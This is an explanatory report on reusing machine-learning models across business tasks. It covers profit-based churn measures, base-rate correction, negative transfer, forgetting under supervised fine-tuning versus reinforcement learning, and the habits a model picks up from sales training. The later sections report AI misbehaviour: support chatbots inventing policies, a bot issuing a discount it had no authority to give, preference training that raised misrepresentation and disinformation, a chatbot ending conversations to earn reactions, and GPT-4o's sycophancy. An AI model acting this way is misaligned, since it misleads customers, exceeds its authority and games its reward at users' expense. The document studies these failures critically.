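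The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. *e-Profits* (Manzoor, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of churn model on two public telecommunications datasets and found that a profit measure ranked them differently from AUC. But for every flagged customer who later left, the measure counts the customer's full estimated value, minus the cost of the offer and contact, as profit. This assumes that every such offer would have worked, which is doubtful given the South American trial in which calls drove customers away.

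If the company has enough labelled cases from the new task, it can recalibrate the scores by fitting a curve that maps each old score to the outcome's observed frequency in that task. If it has few such cases but knows how common the outcome is, a simpler correction may work.

### Correcting for a changed base rate

The base rate is the share of people for whom the outcome is true. Suppose 20% of the people on the email list want the family plan, but only 5% of customers in support chats do. Flores and colleagues give a correction that is easiest to write in terms of odds, which are p / (1 − p):

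new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)],

where π₀ is the base rate in the original data and π is the base rate in the new task. A score of 0.7 has odds of 2.33. Multiplying by 0.0526/0.25, or about 0.21, gives new odds of 0.49 and a probability of 0.33. This is well below the threshold of 0.6, so the support team should not make the offer. A customer would need an original score of about 0.88 to reach the threshold.

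The formula holds only if the old scores were well calibrated and P(x | Y) is the same in both settings. The second condition means that people who want the upgrade must have the same mix of characteristics in both settings, and so must people who don't. This is often a reasonable assumption in medicine, where a disease produces similar symptoms whether it is common or rare. It also holds when the base rates differ only because of how the developers sampled the training data. For example, a company might train a model on equal numbers of randomly chosen buyers and non-buyers, although only 5% of real visitors buy. A score of 0.5 then corresponds to a probability of 0.05.

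The condition is harder to defend for support chats. On the email list, heavy use of the app may indicate interest in a bigger plan, but among people who are complaining, it may only mean they have run into more bugs.

Applying the correction in the wrong case can make a good model worse. If the only difference is covariate shift, meaning that support chats include fewer of the kind of people who want upgrades, the original 0.7 is still correct, and changing it to 0.33 would introduce an error. The base rate falls from 20% to 5% either way, so the company has to check the outcomes of some customers at different scores to tell whether the correction applies.

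Flores and colleagues also caution that when the characteristics influence the outcome, rather than the reverse, the outcome is often the time until some event. These problems need different methods, such as survival analysis. Churn is this kind of outcome, so the odds formula is a poor default for a churn model.

### When the action changes the outcome

An upgrade offer mostly finds people who already want the plan. A retention offer is supposed to change what the customer does, so the company has to compare its costs with the uplift, not with p. Verbeke and colleagues set out a formula for the profit of a retention campaign. For each customer contacted, it simplifies to

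profit = (b₀ − b₁)V − c − (1 − b₁)d,

where b₀ is the chance that she leaves if the company does nothing, b₁ is the chance that she leaves if contacted, V is the value of a customer who stays, c is the cost of contact, and d is the cost of the discount, which the formula assumes goes to everyone who stays.

A campaign with a positive uplift can still lose money. In group B from the earlier calling example, 20% leave without a call and 12% leave with one. If V is £100, a call costs £2 and the discount costs £5, the profit is 8 − 2 − 4.40, or £1.60 per call. If the discount costs £10, the company loses £2.80 per call, although the calls prevent just as many departures. The discount is expensive because most of the people who receive it would have stayed anyway (80 of every 88, if the calls drive no one away).

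The £30 expected loss from an unwanted offer in a support chat could arise because the offer makes an upset customer, who is worth £200, 15 percentage points more likely to cancel. The company would need a randomised trial to estimate that increase, because a model of who wants upgrades doesn't measure how offers affect cancellations.

Verbeke and colleagues provide a framework but do not test it in a real campaign. They admit that exact costs may be hard to obtain and suggest averaging the profit over a range of plausible values when the company is unsure.

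### Training a model on profit

A single threshold is also too crude when some customers are worth much more than others. Gómez-Vargas, Maldonado and Vairetti (2023) derive a separate threshold for each customer in *A Predict-and-Optimize Approach to Profit-Driven Churn Prevention*. They assume that a fixed share of the customers who would otherwise leave accept the offer and stay. Suppose that share is 30%, contact costs £1 and the discount costs £10. An offer to someone who would have stayed anyway loses £11. An offer to a would-be leaver worth £100 gains an average of 0.3 × (100 − 10) − 1, or £26. The company should therefore make the offer to a £100 customer if the customer's chance of leaving is above 11/37, or about 0.30. For a customer worth £500, the average gain is £146 and the threshold falls to about 0.07.

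The loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, can also include these costs. The usual loss functions give errors about £500 and £100 customers the same weight. Gómez-Vargas and colleagues instead used regret, the money lost compared with the best decision in hindsight. With the figures above, missing a would-be leaver worth £500 has a regret of £146, while a needless offer has a regret of £11. The decision switches abruptly at the threshold, which makes training difficult, so they also tried replacing the switch with a smooth curve.

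Their approach had the highest average profit across 12 datasets. All 12 came from one Chilean mutual fund company, one for each month of 2017, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent datasets would be. The profit calculations also assume that every customer planning to leave is equally likely to accept an offer, so they don't show what real offers would have earned.

In *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, Lemmens and Gupta predict each customer's profit lift, the change in profit that an offer would cause after subtracting its cost. This combines uplift with the customer's value. Their loss function gives more weight to errors about customers with more profit at stake, and their method also calculates how many customers to target. In two field experiments, the method led to significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models.

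Lemmens and Gupta told Rotterdam School of Management (2020) that they kept the incentive a company would otherwise have used and changed only who received it. The gain therefore came from better targeting. They speculate that a single campaign could raise a company's overall profits by at least 4%, but that figure is not an experimental result.

A model trained on profit is harder to reuse because its weights reflect the discount, margins and customer values of one campaign. If the company doubles the discount or uses the model for complaints, it can't fix the problem by choosing a new cut-off, as it could with a well-calibrated probability, whatever the new ratio of costs. A company that expects to use a model for several jobs may do better to keep predictions and costs separate, even if that makes the first campaign somewhat less profitable.

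### Wrong answers and needless handovers

A company that uses a language model in support faces the same kind of choice. Here p is the probability that the chatbot's answer is right, and the alternative to answering is to hand the customer over to a person. If a handover is worth H, the chatbot should answer when pG − (1 − p)L is greater than H, which means

p > (L + H) / (L + G).

In the earlier chatbot example, a right answer was worth £2 and a handover £1, while a wrong answer lost £5 on a sales question and £60 on a question about refund deadlines. For answering to be worth at least as much as handing over, the chatbot needs to be about 86% likely to be right on a sales question and 98.4% on a refund question. A needless handover wastes only £1, so 61 of them cost the company as much as one wrong refund answer that it could have handed over. A support team that tries to keep its handover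 rate as low as it was in sales is probably letting the chatbot answer too many refund questions.

If the chatbot can also approve or refuse claims, the company needs two thresholds, with human review for cases between them. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives such thresholds for predicting heart failure. In its example, the system makes an automatic negative decision when the probability is below 0.05 and a positive one when it is 0.8 or above, and refers everyone else for review.

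Suppose a staff review of a refund claim costs £4, refusing a valid claim costs £60 and paying an invalid one costs £40. By the same formulas, the chatbot should refuse a claim only if the chance that it is valid is below 4/60, or about 0.07, and approve it only if the chance is at least 1 − 4/40, or 0.9. The formulas assume that reviewers never make mistakes. If they sometimes do, the company should add the expected cost of those mistakes to the £4, and will then send fewer claims for review.

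It is hard to get a trustworthy probability p from a language model. Its tone doesn't show whether an answer is right, because it can word a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that fixed cost thresholds become unreliable when a model's probabilities are overconfident, and that older methods don't let the model abstain. As a first estimate of p, a company could use the share of past answers on a topic that staff judged correct, though this average can hide rare, serious errors.

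### What support errors have cost

Some wrong answers from support chatbots have become public. These cases show the consequences of errors in support, but they are not evidence that any of the companies had reused a sales model.

The best-documented case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction within a week.

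Air Canada refused, though an employee admitted in February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The airline then argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal rejected this, reasoning that a chatbot is part of the company's website and customers have no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees. Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is evidence about the cost of a wrong answer, not about language models specifically.

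The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at such short notice at full fare, so the airline sold two tickets because of the wrong answer. A company that trained a chatbot only on whether customers bought would have counted this conversation as a success.

Errors can also be costly when the chatbot offers customers too much. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shop whose chatbot gave a customer a discount code it had no authority to issue. The customer paid a deposit on a large order and asked for the discount. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so the shop lost a sale and the customer didn't get the promised price.

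In April 2025, an AI customer support system embarrassed Anysphere, the company that makes the AI coding tool Cursor, by citing a login policy that did not exist. Users had found that switching between devices logged them out. When some wrote to support, the system, called "Sam", replied that this was expected behaviour under a new policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription" as a security feature. Michael Truell, the company's co-founder, apologised on Reddit and said that the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

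Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, but gives no count. The bug had already annoyed people, so it is unclear how many cancelled because of the false answer. Still, handing the conversation to an employee would have taken only a few minutes of their time, and it might have led the company to the bug sooner.

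## What fine-tuned weights help and harm on another task

Suppose the language app company wants to fine-tune a chatbot for complaints on 500 well-handled support conversations. It could start from its sales chatbot or from the parent model. The sales chatbot already has the product knowledge, but sales training may have damaged other abilities that support needs.

### The test for negative transfer

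Wang and colleagues give a formal test for whether the source helps or harms. Let S be the source data, T the target data and A a training method, and let R be the expected error on the target task of the model that A produces. Negative transfer occurs if

R(A(S, T)) > R(A(∅, T)),

where ∅ means that the method gets no source data. The left side minus the right side is the negative transfer gap. For reused weights, the natural equivalent of leaving out S is to start from the parent model. The company would train the sales chatbot and the parent on the same 500 conversations and compare their errors on fresh ones. If the sales chatbot gets 12% wrong and the parent gets 9% wrong, the gap is 3 points and the company should use the parent, even if 12% is better than anyone expected.

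Both sides of the test must use the same method. If an engineer spends a week tuning one chatbot and an hour on the other, any difference between them may come from the extra effort. Wang and colleagues also reject comparing a method with the best possible method that uses only target data. By that standard, a bad method would show negative transfer even if it ignored the source completely.

The result depends on how much target data there is. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a model to sort digital camera photos into 31 categories, with the help of labelled product images from Amazon. They varied what share of the camera photos in the training set had labels.

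| Camera photos with labels | Accuracy with Amazon images | Accuracy without them | Effect of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 2.5% | 73.7 points better |
| 10% | 78.6% | 50.2% | 28.4 points better |
| 30% | 80.2% | 78.7% | 1.5 points better |
| 50% | 84.5% | 89.1% | 4.6 points worse |

Every row used the same Amazon images, but the model trained without them improved faster as labels became available. A sales chatbot could likewise be a better starting point with 500 support conversations but a worse one with 50,000, so the company should repeat the test as it collects more data.

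How the source differs from the target also matters. In a similar experiment by Wang and colleagues, with webcam photos as the source, unfamiliar inputs did less damage than labels that no longer meant the same thing. When they distorted every source image but left the labels correct, the source still raised accuracy by 6.5 points. When they gave each image a 90% chance of distortion and a 90% chance of a randomly chosen label, the source lowered accuracy by 8.2 points.

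A company that still has the source data can try to keep only the useful part. Wang and colleagues added a component that gives less weight to source examples that look unlike the target. In the last row of the table, this raised accuracy from 84.5% to 93.2%, higher than the accuracy without the Amazon images. Someone who has only the finished weights can't do this, which is a reason to keep the training data.

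### How further training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. For an input x and an example answer made of words y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

−Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each word after seeing the ones before it. A word with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to this loss and a word with probability 0.1 adds 2.3. After each batch of examples, the training algorithm moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

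Fine-tuning on sales can help with support because both jobs use many of the same features, the internal signals that a model computes from its input. To answer either a buyer's question or a complaint, the chatbot has to work out which plan the customer means, whether she has already tried the app, and what "it won't let me" refers to. Five hundred conversations are too few to teach a model all this from scratch, but they may be enough to teach a model that already has these features how to handle a refund.

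Fine-tuning can harm performance on another task because the loss measures only performance on the training examples. If a training step makes sales messages more probable but makes the model worse at following a five-part refund procedure, the loss doesn't reflect the damage. The model uses the same weights for both tasks, so thousands of such steps can overwrite features it used for other work.

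Some examples do more of this damage than others. Each training step changes the weights more when the training text is less probable under the model. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces much of the forgetting in SFT to words where the model is almost certain of one continuation but the training text has another. Leaving those words out of the loss greatly reduced the decline in general ability. Sales chats probably contain many of them. The parent model would normally answer "how do I cancel?" with instructions, while a successful seller might answer with a discount.

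Training a model to phrase its answers differently can cause errors even if every training example is correct. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, proved this for a simple classifier that chooses among several ways of expressing each of two answers. Suppose a chatbot assigns "no" a total probability of 60%, split evenly among ten phrasings, and "yes" 40%, all on "Yes, absolutely!" If it always sends the most probable phrase, it will say yes, because each way of saying no has only 6%. Training on chats in which sellers usually say yes in the same words but say no in many different ways could produce this imbalance.

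In the proof, a model that starts with perfect accuracy on an earlier task begins to make errors on it after supervised fine-tuning on a new one. The same model keeps that accuracy if training rewards any correct answer, however it is phrased. The proof assumes a very simple model and a limited period of training, so it shows that style alone can cause forgetting, but not how often this happens in chatbots.

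### Why subject matter is a poor guide

A model learns whatever helps it fit its training labels, which may have little to do with the subject of the task. People still usually judge whether a model is worth reusing by whether the two tasks are about the same thing, a standard that would make the sales chatbot an excellent choice for support.

In *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, Mohamud and Brink (2025) trained an image classifier to tell dogs from cats with about 94% accuracy, then used it on four other pairs. Without retraining, it was highly accurate at telling camels from beds and cattle from beds, but slightly worse than guessing at telling coffee from coins and coffee from bread. Retraining only the last layer, which turns the features into an answer, improved all four, and the two coffee tasks gained most.

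A bed doesn't look much like a cat. Mohamud and Brink argue that the classifier had partly learned to recognise backgrounds, because people photograph dogs, camels and cattle mostly outdoors, and cats and beds mostly indoors. Although they chose the pairs with this in mind, they did not measure the backgrounds, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

A second experiment, which allowed better control, used images of two digits side by side. A network learned to name the left digit, then its last layer was retrained to name the right one. The more often the two digits matched in the training data, the more accurately the retrained network named the right digit. Even when the digits were unrelated, accuracy was well above the 10% expected from guessing, because the network still carried some information that its first task didn't need. When the tasks had little in common, retraining more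 layers helped considerably.

Features can also be useful when they relate to the new task in the opposite way from the old one. In a small simulation by Mohamud and Brink, a model did worse than guessing on a negatively related task, but did well after retraining flipped the sign. Likewise, if the company's sign-up score ranks the most loyal subscribers last, a few hundred retention records could be enough to make it useful.

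For language models, the form of the task may matter more than its subject. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They used two datasets for each of three tasks: judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. Models fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on the other for the same task outscored the original model in 23 of 24 cases. The two datasets often covered different subjects, such as reviews of films and reviews of businesses.

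The exception was a small Qwen model, which became 10% worse at translating software text after training on everyday sentences. Training on software text made it 4% better at translating everyday sentences, so a gain in one direction doesn't guarantee a gain in the other.

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of task generally made it worse at a different kind. To find out why, Li, Sen and colleagues replaced key parts of each task's input, such as the word "tedious" in a film review, with a blank, and estimated which connections between the model's components mattered most to the answer. They then took the components on the 400 most important connections for each task and compared them across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks. The more these components overlapped, the more training on the first task tended to worsen performance on the second.

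To test whether the shared components caused the losses, the researchers froze them and trained only the rest of the model. In all nine combinations they tried, the score on the second task was 2% to 84% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. This supports their explanation, but some of the improvement may come from changing fewer weights, since they don't report freezing an equal number of other components for comparison.

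Component overlap alone can't predict whether a transfer will help. In one Llama model, two review datasets had a 40% overlap, and training on one improved performance on the other by 52%. Film reviews and translation had a 34% overlap in the same model, but training on the reviews cut the translation score by 99%. Transfer seems to help when both tasks need the same thing from the shared components and to hurt when they need different things. Sales and support may share many components because both are conversations about the app, but they sometimes need different replies to the same message.

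### Do gains from maths training spread?

Researchers have studied this question most closely with mathematics, where a program can check the answers. They compare SFT with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The results matter to a business because a vendor may have used either method, though none of these studies involves customer support.

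In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same maths questions. One copy learned by SFT from a larger model's worked solutions, and another learned by RL with a reward for correct answers. The table gives the average score on four tests of each kind.

| Tests | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
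|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science and coding | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tests without extended reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

SFT on maths improved other reasoning but seriously harmed performance elsewhere. The instruction-following score fell from 69.2 to 42.3 after SFT, while it was 70.0 after RL. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published models and found the same advantage for RL, although those models differed in many other ways. The paper reports 60.0 for RL on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.

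Some of these changes probably reflect the form of the answers more than the model's ability. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One of the tests was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score roughly 10%. The original model scored 9.2%, the RL version 45.7%, and a version trained by SFT on a larger model's solutions 1.1%. Even a model with no knowledge could guess, so the 1.1% score suggests the SFT version mostly failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. Part of the RL version's gain may likewise come from learning to state a final answer clearly.

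Answers in the wrong format can harm a business as much as a loss of knowledge. If the support system expects a refund request in a fixed layout and the chatbot writes a friendly paragraph, the customer gets no refund. But a format problem is easier to fix, so the company should read some of the failed answers before concluding that the chatbot has lost knowledge.

*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that models tuned on maths with either method lose ability on tasks that don't involve reasoning, though models tuned with RL lose less. It also reports that RL's gains outside maths are small, so the large improvements Huan and colleagues found may depend on their choice of model and tests.

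### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) give the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning (RL) harms performance on other tasks less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, trying dozens of training settings for each method. They then compared each method's best trade-offs between scores on the new task and scores on a set of unrelated tests. RL improved the new task while barely changing the unrelated scores, whereas SFT lost much more on the unrelated tests to reach similar scores on the new task.

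Shenfeld and colleagues found that the loss depended on how far training had moved the model's answers away from those of its parent. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for an input x is

Σ P₀(y | x) × log [P₀(y | x) / P(y | x)],

summed over possible answers y, where P₀ is the parent's probability and P is the fine-tune's. If the parent gives two answers 50% each and the fine-tune gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.02. If the fine-tune gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. The average divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. It needs no data from the old tasks, so a company can calculate it even if it doesn't know everything that the parent could do.

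RL tends to keep the divergence small because it starts from answers the model already gives and makes the good ones more common. SFT can pull the model towards answers it would never have written. But in the image experiment, when Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT on the set of correct labels closest to the original model's own answers, it caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model did as well as RL. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than whether the method is RL or SFT.

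Later work supports this. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), SFT on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model, whose own answers were presumably more like the large model's. After SFT, the smaller Qwen model even beat the RL models on a hard science test. Hou and colleagues point out that RL also usually sees more data. Their first comparison used eight answers per question for RL and one for SFT. When they gave SFT as many answers as RL, about 138,000 in total, it matched RL on general reasoning. SFT on a mixture of answers from two models did better than RL, but 90% of the mixture came from a model already trained by RL, so a company would still have to pay for RL.

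The learning rate and batch size also affect how much a model forgets. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. Compared with the settings that gave the best tool-use score, a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but preserved 9.27 points more on earlier skills. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is about one question. In a separate test on a Llama model, supervised fine-tuning with suitable settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

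These results weaken the claim that SFT must cause forgetting, but they don't overturn Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison, which also covered many settings. Most of Joshi and colleagues' experiments compare SFT with another way of learning from examples, not with RL. The experiments do show that a developer who looks only at the new task can easily choose settings that do great damage. Joshi and colleagues suggest choosing settings with the highest sum of gain and retention, or the highest gain within a fixed limit on forgetting.

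*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that KL divergence did not fully predict forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model. RL preserved more of the internal components behind the model's earlier skills but learned the new task more slowly. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of distance and found that two training runs moved a model almost equally far, but one preserved 83% of the model's earlier performance and the other 95%.

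RL seems to be the safer default for keeping old skills, though careful SFT can come close. Neither method corrects a bad objective. A sales chatbot trained by RL on completed purchases might follow instructions as well as the model it was tuned from and still push every customer to buy. General skill tests are unlikely to detect this behavior. The company should ask its vendor who wrote the training answers, what learning rate it used, and whether it tested anything besides sales.

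### Reject, try or train

A company may also reuse a training recipe instead of finished weights. For example, if adding written explanations to the training data improved the sales chatbot, the team may want to do the same for support. In *Knowing When Not to Reuse*, Li, Feng and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) studied how well such recipes transfer. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and three kinds of task: answering questions about finance, writing SQL database queries, and calling software functions. For each kind, they took recipes from work on one dataset and tried them on another.

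The first analysis was a retrospective comparison of 24 cases. Each case compared a model trained with the recipe to a control that had the same parent model, amount of data and computing budget. The recipe raised the target score in 11 cases, left it unchanged in 3 and lowered it in 10. Each of the three kinds of task had both rises and falls, although the source and target were always closely related in subject.

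Many of the changes were tiny. The SQL test had 400 questions and the function-calling test had 444, and four of the ten falls were a single question each. Each comparison also used only one random seed, so the counts of 11 and 10 would probably change if the researchers repeated the experiment. Related recipes don't guarantee a gain, but we can't conclude from these cases that such recipes fail nearly half the time.

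The side effects were much larger than the gains on the target. Li, Feng and colleagues also tested how well each model still followed instructions, counting the prompts on which it obeyed every instruction and the individual instructions it obeyed. Of the 11 recipes that raised the target score, only 3 improved both measures. Ordinary SFT on SQL gained 2.25 points on its target, or nine questions, but lost 22.7 points on prompts and 18.7 on individual instructions. A function-calling recipe gained 1.35 points on its target but lost 11.1 and 8.2 on the same two measures.

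To avoid such mistakes, they propose deciding whether to reject a recipe, give it a short trial or train with it in full. The decision starts with two numbers between 0 and 1:

- The strength of the past evidence, S. A gain of 2 points or more on the source task counts as 1, and smaller gains count proportionally. The team then multiplies by 1 for repeated controlled comparisons, 0.75 for a single one, and 0.5 for an outside result whose origin it has checked.
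- The match with the present situation, A. This is the average of five scores, for the kind of task, the training data, the software, the parent model and the output format. Each is 1 for a match, 0.5 if unknown and 0 for a mismatch.

The team calculates Q = S × A. It rejects the recipe if Q is below 0.30 or there is a definite conflict, such as an incompatible output format. It goes straight to full training only if Q is at least 0.70 and the evidence comes from repeated comparisons. In all other cases, it runs a short trial if a realistic one is possible.

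If a recipe gained 1.5 points in one controlled comparison, S is 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. If four of the five conditions match and one is unknown, A is 0.9 and Q is 0.51, so the recipe gets a trial. Multiplying S by A prevents an impressive past result from making up for a poor match. A recipe with S = 1 and A = 0.2 has a Q of 0.2, whereas averaging would give 0.6.

The short trial starts from the model that the team would update and uses about a fifth of the full training budget. The recipe passes if the target score improves enough, the other abilities stay within set limits and nothing breaks. To check the trial, the researchers ran both it and the full training for another 24 candidates, including those that failed the trial. The two runs moved the target score in the same direction for 20 candidates. When the trial used only a twentieth of the budget, that fell to 15.

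Of the ten candidates that passed the trial, eight turned out to be beneficial and two harmful. One of the harmful ones gained 15 points in the trial but lost 3 after full training. The method therefore tests every fully trained model again, on separate data, before it replaces the old one. The new model must gain at least half a point on its target, lose no more than one point on either of the other two tasks, and still follow instructions acceptably.

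On those 24 candidates, the scoring rule and trials together would have approved 9 of the 10 beneficial recipes and 2 of the 8 harmful ones. An alternative rule that added the scores and had no automatic rejection would have approved 8 beneficial recipes and 5 harmful ones. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25).

The evidence from complete runs is stronger. Each policy had 36 hours of GPU time to improve the model on all three tasks. Reusing every recipe that had worked before left the average score at its starting value of 42.5. Giving every usable recipe a short trial, whatever its history, raised the score to 45.5, and the full procedure raised it to 47.0. Short trials therefore achieved about two-thirds of the full procedure's gain without using any past scores. In an earlier 24-hour pilot, the full procedure adopted no recipes and left the model unchanged.

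These results all come from one small model, and people had to specify the conditions for a match by hand. The success rates may not carry over to a sales chatbot, but the order of the steps also makes sense for finished weights. The language app company would first rule out definite conflicts, such as a chatbot that can't produce refund requests in the required layout. It would then train the sales chatbot and the parent for a fifth of the planned time and compare them on support questions and general instruction-following. Since short trials sometimes favor the wrong model, it should keep the parent as a fallback until the fully trained sales chatbot has beaten a fully trained version of the parent.

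## Habits learned from training for sales, engagement and warmth

A chatbot trained for sales can keep all its earlier skills and still pick up habits that make it bad at support. Training rewards whole answers, so it reinforces everything successful answers have in common, including habits nobody meant to teach.

Suppose the language app company has its chatbot write two pitches, shows both to a customer, and trains the chatbot on the one she prefers. Some pitches contain an invented claim, such as a money-back guarantee that the app doesn't offer. Let p be the share of pitches with an invented claim, and w the chance that such a pitch beats one without. When both pitches in a pair contain an invented claim, the winner always does. When only one does, the winner contains it with probability w. The share among winning pitches is therefore

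p² + 2p(1 − p)w = p + (2w − 1)p(1 − p).

If p is 10% and w is 60%, 11.8% of the winners contain an invented claim. If the chatbot copied the winners' habits exactly and the company repeated the process ten times, the share would rise to 43%.

w can be above 50% even if customers don't care about the claims themselves. They may just like vivid pitches, and vivid pitches may contain more invented details. Flattery, pressure to decide quickly and silence about the free plan could all spread in the same way. On the other hand, if customers recognised false claims and rejected them, w would be below 50% and training would make the chatbot more honest. A lot depends on what the audience can see at the moment it chooses.

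### Selling to a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for voters, and social media posts about news articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters with different biographies, who chose between competing texts.

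El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages and trains on the one that most of the audience prefers, along with the reasoning that led to it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the messages. El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and had GPT-4o check the messages for problems such as product claims that contradicted the description or went beyond it.

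| Share of messages with the problem | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
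| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across all five problems, the rate of problem outputs rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the product description for a watch case didn't mention its material. The untrained model didn't mention it either, while the model trained with text feedback praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone".

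The relative figures make these changes sound larger than they are. El and Zou's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation, but the share of Qwen's social media posts containing it rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. The 57.1% rise in misrepresentation means that one more sales pitch in about 200 contained it.

The abstract also combines results from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama after text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised deceptive marketing by only 5.7%. The sales figure means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, compared with 50% if training had no effect.

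The evidence on sales is the weakest of the three. Qwen barely improved at selling, winning 50.1% of contests after one kind of training and 50.5% after the other, so better selling can't explain its extra misrepresentation. That increase may be due to chance. If each model wrote one pitch per product, Qwen's largest increase was about five extra bad pitches out of 1,024, and Llama's was about three. Qwen's increase of about 32 bad social media posts is much harder to attribute to chance.

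Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation, even though they became more popular with the simulated readers. Pleasing an audience doesn't always make a model less truthful, so a company can't know the direction of the effect without measuring it.

Errors by GPT-4o could also affect the results. El and Zou labelled 20 examples of each problem by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 sales pitches. But when GPT-4o flags only about 1% of pitches, even rare false alarms can make up much of the total, and 20 examples are too few to measure such a low rate. El and Zou also point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication, which might make w lower than it was with simulated customers.

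The study tested each model on the task it had trained for, so it doesn't show what happens when a company reuses a model for another. It does show a habit that a sales chatbot might bring to customer support. Nobody knows whether a chatbot that invents a silicone case to win a sale would also invent a refund policy to calm a complaint.

### Training on real users' reactions

In a test at Meta, Han and colleagues randomly assigned real users to the existing chatbot or to one of two versions trained to earn heart reactions. The version trained with a moderate weight on hearts earned them 9.7% more often than the existing chatbot, and the version with a heavy weight earned them 28% more often. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But the heavily weighted version in particular sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily. Users often put hearts on warm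 farewells, so the model had probably learned that saying goodbye earned hearts. In customer support, a model with the same habit could close a complaint before anyone had solved it.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it flatter its users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

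OpenAI trains these models with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small shift in the weights on the two signals can change which answer wins. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the ratings signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on ratings, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4 and the scores stay the same, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

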